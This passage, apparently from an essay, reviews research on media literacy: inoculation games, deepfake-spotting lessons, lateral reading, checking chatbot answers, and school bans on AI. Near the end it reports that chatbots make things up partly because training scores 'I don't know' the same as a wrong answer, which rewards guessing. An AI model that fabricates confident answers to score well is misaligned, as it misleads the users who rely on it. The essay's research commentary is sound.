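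One study of the game Bad News, with 1,002 participants in India, did find a sizeable improvement (d = 0.45). But everyone rated the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. They found no improvement, although their sample was large enough to detect one of about 0.3 standard deviations. Each set contained only two true headlines, so this test was not very precise either.

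### Lessons compared by d′ and c

The same criticism applies to ordinary media literacy lessons. Stafford's newsletter post *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected new data instead of reanalysing old results. They found that prominent interventions against misinformation reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism.

A larger comparison, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, uses individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Its main analysis covers 19,260 of those participants. The changes in d′ and c below come from the paper's supporting tables. The other columns apply those changes to the invented reader introduced at the start, who accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones.

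| | Change in d′ | Change in c | True news accepted | False news accepted | Mistakes per 100 stories if 5 are false | Mistakes per 100 stories if 50 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | None | None | 70% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Media literacy lesson | +0.08 | +0.11 | 68% | 25% | 32 | 29 |
| Inoculation | 0.00 | +0.10 | 66% | 26% | 33 | 30 |
| Payment for right answers | +0.20 | −0.02 | 74% | 27% | 26 | 27 |

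After a media literacy lesson, a reader might believe less false news but also reject slightly more true news. In a test with equal numbers of true and false stories, the lesson would help this reader a little. If only five stories in 100 were false, which is closer to most people's ordinary news, the reader would do slightly worse than before, making about two more mistakes per 100 stories.

The paper's conclusion that media literacy lessons don't improve discrimination is slightly too strong. The plausible range for the change in discrimination (d′) runs from just below zero to 0.16, so a small improvement is more likely than none. The evidence that lessons increase doubt is firmer, with a plausible range for c of 0.05 to 0.16.

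The paper also reports that discrimination had improved three to four weeks later. Its tables suggest that people without lessons improved too, so this probably isn't a delayed benefit of teaching. The researchers excluded more than a quarter of participants from the analysis for choosing the middle of a rating scale. These people may have been unsure, and a lesson might have helped them.

Paying people for right answers worked best, and it didn't make them more doubtful. Being paid doesn't teach people anything about news, so these participants must already have had some skill they weren't using. This fits Pfänder and Altay's view that motivation may be what is missing. It also suggests that a course could help by making students care about accuracy, even if it taught them few new techniques.

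### The inoculation researchers reply

Researchers who support inoculation have responded with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more inclined to doubt.

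Stafford finds this fairly persuasive, partly because the researchers registered their plans and published their data and code. But all 33 experiments come from the same research group, and if they share a flaw, running more like them won't remove it. For example, if the false headlines had unusually clear signs of manipulation, participants might get very good at spotting those signs without getting better at judging a calmly written false report.

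The disagreement may partly be about what the lessons should teach. Inoculation trains people to notice manipulation, which is related to falsehood but distinct from it. A true report of a flood can use highly emotional language, and a false story about a sweetener can read like a dull press release. Inoculation can therefore make people better at judging manipulative headlines in an experiment but do little for their judgement of ordinary news.

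Some inoculation researchers have also tried to reduce the extra doubt. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises in which players found out whether their judgements were right. In Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one of these experiments, with 2,558 participants, those who only played Bad News became more doubtful by 0.35 standard deviations and no better at telling true from false. Those who also did the exercises became more doubtful by 0.16 standard deviations and very slightly better at telling true from false (d = 0.06).

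Feedback makes sense as a remedy because it corrects people both when they believe false headlines and when they reject true ones. A game that teaches only the tricks of false news doesn't show players when they have called a true headline false, but an exercise with answers does.

Pfänder and Altay are working on a broader comparison that may settle some of this. In *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), they plan to collect participants' individual answers from many research groups and calculate each intervention's effect on d′ and c. They will also test whether the effects differ by age, by type of intervention, and by whether the news fits people's politics. They registered the plan in December 2024, before analysing any data, and were still gathering studies in June 2025.

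### Can teaching doubt backfire?

In a 2017 essay, the technology researcher danah boyd asked whether media literacy had backfired. American schools had taught students to question the media and look things up for themselves, but many Americans already distrusted experts and news organisations and believed that each person should work out the truth alone. Someone with those beliefs who learns to question a newspaper may find a website that confirms their suspicion, and become more confident in it because they did some research. In boyd's view, critical thinking can lead people away from reliable sources if they have no shared idea of what makes a source reliable.

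The small rise in doubt after many lessons fits the first part of this argument. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Doubting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. For example, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think that rejecting sound evidence that a vaccine works is probably more harmful than believing that phone masts cause COVID-19.

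Headline tests leave the rest of boyd's argument untested, because they end before people look for another source. The Bihar trial comes a little closer, since researchers asked students whom they would trust. Four months after the course, the students trusted unreliable sources such as rumours less than the comparison group did. Their trust in reliable sources such as doctors had not risen, and may have fallen slightly (by 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance). The course had therefore not produced the wholesale distrust that boyd describes.

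The lessons tried to teach students both to recognise false news and to find trustworthy sources. They endorsed no news outlets, but they told students which authorities to consult on which subjects, such as government health workers for medical questions. A course that only listed the tricks of false news would leave students to find trustworthy sources alone, and boyd expects them to go wrong when they do.

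None of these trials measured whether participants used AI, so they can't show whether media literacy lessons protect people who get news from chatbots. Most of the students in Bihar didn't use the internet, and the experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed were published in journals in 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. A student who has learned to ask who is behind a claim might ask a chatbot the same question, or might let the chatbot do the checking and lose the habit. To test this, researchers would need to follow trained and untrained students for months, record how they use AI, and then have them judge news without it.

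## What should schools and AI tools teach about judging news?

To prepare students for AI, teachers can draw on older lessons in spotting the flaws in a fake and checking a story against other sources. Tips for spotting flaws go out of date quickly because image generators keep improving. Checking sources remains more useful, but students now also need to learn that a second AI answer is often not an independent source. Trials of chatbots that ask questions before giving an answer have so far found no lasting gain in people's ability to judge news without help.

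### Spotting fake pictures

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on recognising AI-generated pictures, using answers from 1,112 Americans. One group read tips, such as looking for merged fingers or inaccurate shadows. Another read the same tips beside example pictures, including one of a man whose reflection brushes its teeth with the wrong arm. A third group hunted for errors in a timed game, a fourth judged ten pictures and learned after each one whether they were right, and a fifth read a paragraph about how image generators work.

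Those who had a lesson and a comparison group that had none then judged five real photographs and ten fakes. About three-quarters of them judged a new set two weeks later.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised straight away | Real photographs recognised straight away | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% | 80% | 68% |
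| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

Only the two sets of tips clearly helped straight away, and after two weeks no group did clearly better than the people who had no lesson.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real photographs, but their tests of this were inconclusive. People who were given tips with pictures recognised four percentage points fewer real photographs than people who had no lesson, though this difference may be due to chance. If the group averages are taken at face value, this lesson made people better at telling real pictures from fake ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.28 to 1.49) but less willing to believe that a picture was real (response bias, c, rose from about −0.35 to −0.09). If only five pictures in 100 were fake, they would make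 about 20 mistakes per 100, compared with 17 for people who had no lesson.

The lesson with example pictures did better when the researchers repeated the study in a preregistered experiment with 561 people. It raised recognition of fakes from 68% to 81% without lowering recognition of real photographs, and two weeks later those who took it were still about nine points ahead. The game again looked less useful because it lowered recognition of real photographs from 83% to 75%.

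Showing real photographs during a lesson may help to keep people from becoming more doubtful of genuine images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. Chen and colleagues suspected that accuracy on real faces fell because the training had included none. In the paper's own study, 32 American intelligence analysts spent half an hour with an expert who showed them seven real pictures along with 50 AI-generated ones. Their accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mainly because they recognised more of the real photographs. However, all the analysts took the training between two rounds of judging, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

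These lessons go out of date quickly. Geissler and colleagues made most of their example pictures with DALL-E 3, an older image generator. Once generators draw hands correctly, the tip about fingers stops working, and it may mislead people who take five normal fingers as proof that a picture is real. Teachers can update the tips, as the researchers suggest, but they would have to keep doing so. People already do little better than chance at detecting videos from some recent generators.

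Looking for flaws also doesn't help with a real photograph that has a false caption. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that such photographs were the most common kind of visual misinformation that 49 fact-checking organisations dealt with in 2026.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading works on such photographs because the reader checks where an item came from, not how it looks. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often trusted features that anyone can copy, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it.

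School students can learn to do this too. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports on six one-hour lessons in a compulsory government course in an urban school district. The researchers trained high school teachers, who taught the lessons over three months. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material.

Accounts of the study differ on how the researchers chose the classes. An early abstract describes matched groups, while the research group's summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes random assignment. If the groups were matched, keener teachers could explain some of the gain. But other researchers have had similar results. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites earlier successes with in-person teaching in middle schools, high schools and colleges.

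Lessons should also mention the limits of lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues found in 2024 that searching online to evaluate a false story can make people more likely to believe it, possibly because most pages that mention a new false story repeat it. Searching for the people behind a story is therefore often safer than searching for the story itself.

Checking is also tiring. When Churina and colleagues asked eight people to check a claim with ordinary web tools, many gave up within five minutes. Since nobody will check every headline, students may need to learn which stories are worth checking as much as how to check them.

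### Checking a chatbot's answer

Chatbots complicate lateral reading, as one hoax shows. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. The railway operator, Network Rail, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services.

Suppose a reader had asked a chatbot about the bridge that night. The chatbot's answer and the web pages below are invented.

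1. The chatbot replies that the earthquake has badly damaged the bridge and that trains have stopped, with a link to a local news site. The reader treats these as two separate claims, because one could be true and the other false.
2. The reader opens the link. The page says that trains have stopped, but its only evidence of damage is the picture, which it credits to "social media".
3. The reader leaves the page and looks up the site, which turns out to repost popular items and to employ no reporters.
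4. The reader looks for someone who could know about the bridge without relying on the picture. A reporter at the scene writes that the bridge looks intact, and Network Rail says that it has stopped trains as a precaution. The reader concludes that trains have stopped but that nobody has confirmed any damage.

The trains were halted only because of the picture, so the halt was not independent evidence of damage, even though it seemed to confirm it. A reader who counted sources that night would have found plenty, all depending on the same fake. Students therefore need to ask where each source got its information, as well as how many sources agree.

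The independence of a second source matters even more when that source is another AI answer. Two chatbots that draw on the same web page will probably agree, and their agreement adds no evidence. Students who follow the usual advice to open a new tab and search now often see an AI summary above the results. They can use that summary to find links, but they haven't checked a claim until they have opened a page whose author had an independent way of knowing whether it was true.

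### Teaching people to question AI

Teachers can already find lessons on checking AI output. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a 60-minute Stanford lesson that applies lateral reading to AI answers, and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate a chatbot's claims.

Some students need help judging AI answers. In a pilot study described in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote that it "gave a detailed response", and another was impressed by how much it covered. Wineburg and Ziv give no figures, so it isn't clear how common such reactions were.

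Wineburg and Ziv's research group is now trying to teach students to ask chatbots for sources, and to tell the chatbots to use people with relevant expertise rather than Reddit threads. They also recommend an approach from Mike Caulfield, an expert on online information, who asks a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim instead of asking whether it is true. The answers are then more likely to mention disagreement among experts. Both habits are easy to teach, but asking for links does little good if students don't open them, and most people in Melumad and Yun's experiments didn't want to.

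Researchers have begun to test AI literacy lessons. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students took a two-hour workshop in which they discussed common problems in AI answers and practised writing prompts. Two days later, they and a group who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with help from a language model. The workshop improved how students managed their use of the model. This result is encouraging, but the test did not involve news, where reasoning alone rarely settles whether an answer is right.

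Researchers also need a way to measure whether people use AI critically. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale, in six studies with 1,341 participants. It covers three things:

- verification, or checking what AI produces and where it came from
- motivation to understand how AI works and where it fails
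- reflection on the wider effects of relying on AI

People who scored higher on the scale also tended to use AI more often, so being critical of AI did not mean avoiding it.

In the last study, 191 adults judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them true. Some statements came with a useful link, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about seven percentage points more correct answers. Scores on the scale explained only about 6% of the differences in accuracy between people, a modest association but similar in size to those for other kinds of literacy.

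The link was strongest when the chatbot gave no useful evidence. Lau and colleagues suggest that critical users looked for evidence elsewhere, and high scorers did report checking more. But the scoring could also explain the link. Participants who admitted they were unsure were marked wrong, whereas a guess between true and false would be right half the time. People who were more willing to commit to an answer would therefore have scored better without judging any better.

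Nobody in the study received any teaching, so it can't show whether teaching people to score higher would make them more accurate. Schools should also be careful about using such questionnaires to grade a course, because students who have just been taught to check AI answers will know which responses are expected.

### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot could in theory tutor students by asking who made a claim and what supports it, until they learn to ask these questions themselves. In the four-week MIT study, Rani and colleagues found only a correlation between guiding questions and better judgement later.

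Jaidka and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw real photographs with misleading captions. One photograph showed Ukraine's president meeting Singapore's, but the caption named New Zealand's prime minister as the visitor. Some participants then got links to sources, some read an explanation, and some talked to a chatbot. The rest saw unrelated content.

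The chatbot asked, one question at a time, whether the picture fitted the caption, whether the evidence fitted the caption, where the claim came from, and what else was known. It gave its verdict only after summing up.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group judged the items better than the comparison group, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The links and the written explanation had no clear effect on judgement. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

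A week later, the chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points relative to the comparison group, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.09). Jaidka and colleagues treat this as a real decline and suggest that the chatbot may have made people in India slightly worse at judging new claims. But they measured the change from the first session, when the chatbot group was ahead, so losing a temporary lead would also show up as a decline. The group had led by about 0.07 points, so losing about 0.10 left the two groups roughly level. This is weak evidence of harm and even weaker evidence of lasting benefit.

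The paper also describes all six test items as misinformation in one place but refers to true items in another. If most were false, some of the immediate gain could have come from people becoming more doubtful.

The chatbot's questions may have failed to teach much because participants knew that an answer was coming. At the end of each conversation, they could comment or carry on, and only 76 of the 6,280 logged conversations contained a substantive reply at that point. Most of these replies accepted the verdict, as when one American wrote, "I will accept this as fact." The chatbot could also be slow and repetitive, which would discourage people from thinking hard about its questions.

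The step-by-step tool that Churina and colleagues built brought no lasting gain either. In Trattner's trial, having people judge claims before they saw the AI's answer also brought no lasting gain. A chatbot that never gives an answer might still help. Even the study by Churina and colleagues doesn't settle this, because their paper says in one part that the tool withheld its verdict and in another that it gave one.

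Talking with a chatbot may also make people think they have learned more than they have. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident and better informed than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at recognising misinformation.

An AI tutor would probably work better if it gave less help as the student improved. Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates all the steps of checking a claim once, then leaves out more of them with each new claim over several sessions. This approach would give people the unaided practice that other chatbots take away, but researchers still need to test it.

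People may not enjoy checking claims on their own, however. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, those who did so rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. A company competing for users has little reason to build the version people like least, so schools may have to ask for it.

### Teach it or ban it?

Schools are getting conflicting guidance about AI. The OECD and the European Commission want every pupil to learn about it, and the 2029 PISA test will assess whether they have. But the two largest school districts in the United States have told many of their students not to use generative AI at school.

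New York's moratorium, announced on 2 September 2026, covers elementary and middle schools. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that parents object to schools experimenting on children with unproven technology.

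New York and Los Angeles, the two school districts that have imposed AI moratoriums, have restricted AI before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and that New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. A ban may be even harder to enforce now because so much ordinary software includes AI. Klein writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that switching generative AI off across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible.

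The parents are right that the evidence is thin. A Stanford review described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This is a reason for caution about putting chatbots in every classroom, but it doesn't show that a ban improves learning. The review also covered learning in general, not judging news.

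Schools can ban students from using AI and still teach about it in news literacy lessons. A teacher can hand out a printed chatbot answer about the bridge in Lancaster and ask the class to find out which parts are true. The students would practise lateral reading and learn how AI answers go wrong without using a chatbot themselves. This would particularly suit younger students, who would practise judging news before they had a tool to do it for them. A ban without such lessons would protect some practice at school but leave students unprepared for the AI summaries on their phones at home.

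Either approach depends on teachers, who often lack training. Albardía, Peña-Fernández and Agirreazkuenaga (2025), in *Technology, education and critical media literacy*, surveyed 141 students of education and communication at a Spanish university and interviewed seven specialists from Spain, the United States and Peru. They found shortcomings in how teachers learn to handle new technology and concluded that these hold back students' critical thinking. The study is small and dates from 2023 and 2024, but the problem is serious for any national plan because few school systems can hand-pick their teachers as the Bihar course did.

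### Whose job is it?

Some people object that teaching AI literacy makes readers responsible for problems that companies created. Wineburg and Ziv describe a paper by OpenAI researchers, who found that a major reason chatbots make things up is that training gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore only raise a chatbot's score. It seems odd to teach millions of students to allow for this when a few companies could change how they train their models. Companies could also use literacy programmes as an excuse, saying that anyone misled by a chatbot should have checked.

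The objection to literacy policy is strongest where readers can't check a claim themselves, as when an AI answer links to a page that doesn't contain it. Literacy policy also helps people with the most time and education first, while correcting a chatbot reaches everyone who uses it.

Wineburg and Ziv reply that "we shouldn't hold our breath waiting for AI companies to fix their models". Students are using chatbots now, and even a few hours of teaching can get them to pay more attention to where information comes from. Better chatbots wouldn't remove the need for this teaching, because people would still see real photographs with false captions, and politicians would still call genuine recordings fake. Readers who can judge news for themselves can also more easily tell whether the companies' products have improved.

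The reply justifies teaching readers, but the companies are still responsible for their chatbots. Readers can decide which stories matter enough to check and whom to trust about them, but only companies can make their chatbots link to the right page and say when the evidence is poor. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a chatbot checking a photograph should show its original caption, its source and the results of an image search, so that users can do the check themselves. If a company says its fact-checking chatbot helps users, they also want the company to test those users later on new claims, without the chatbot.
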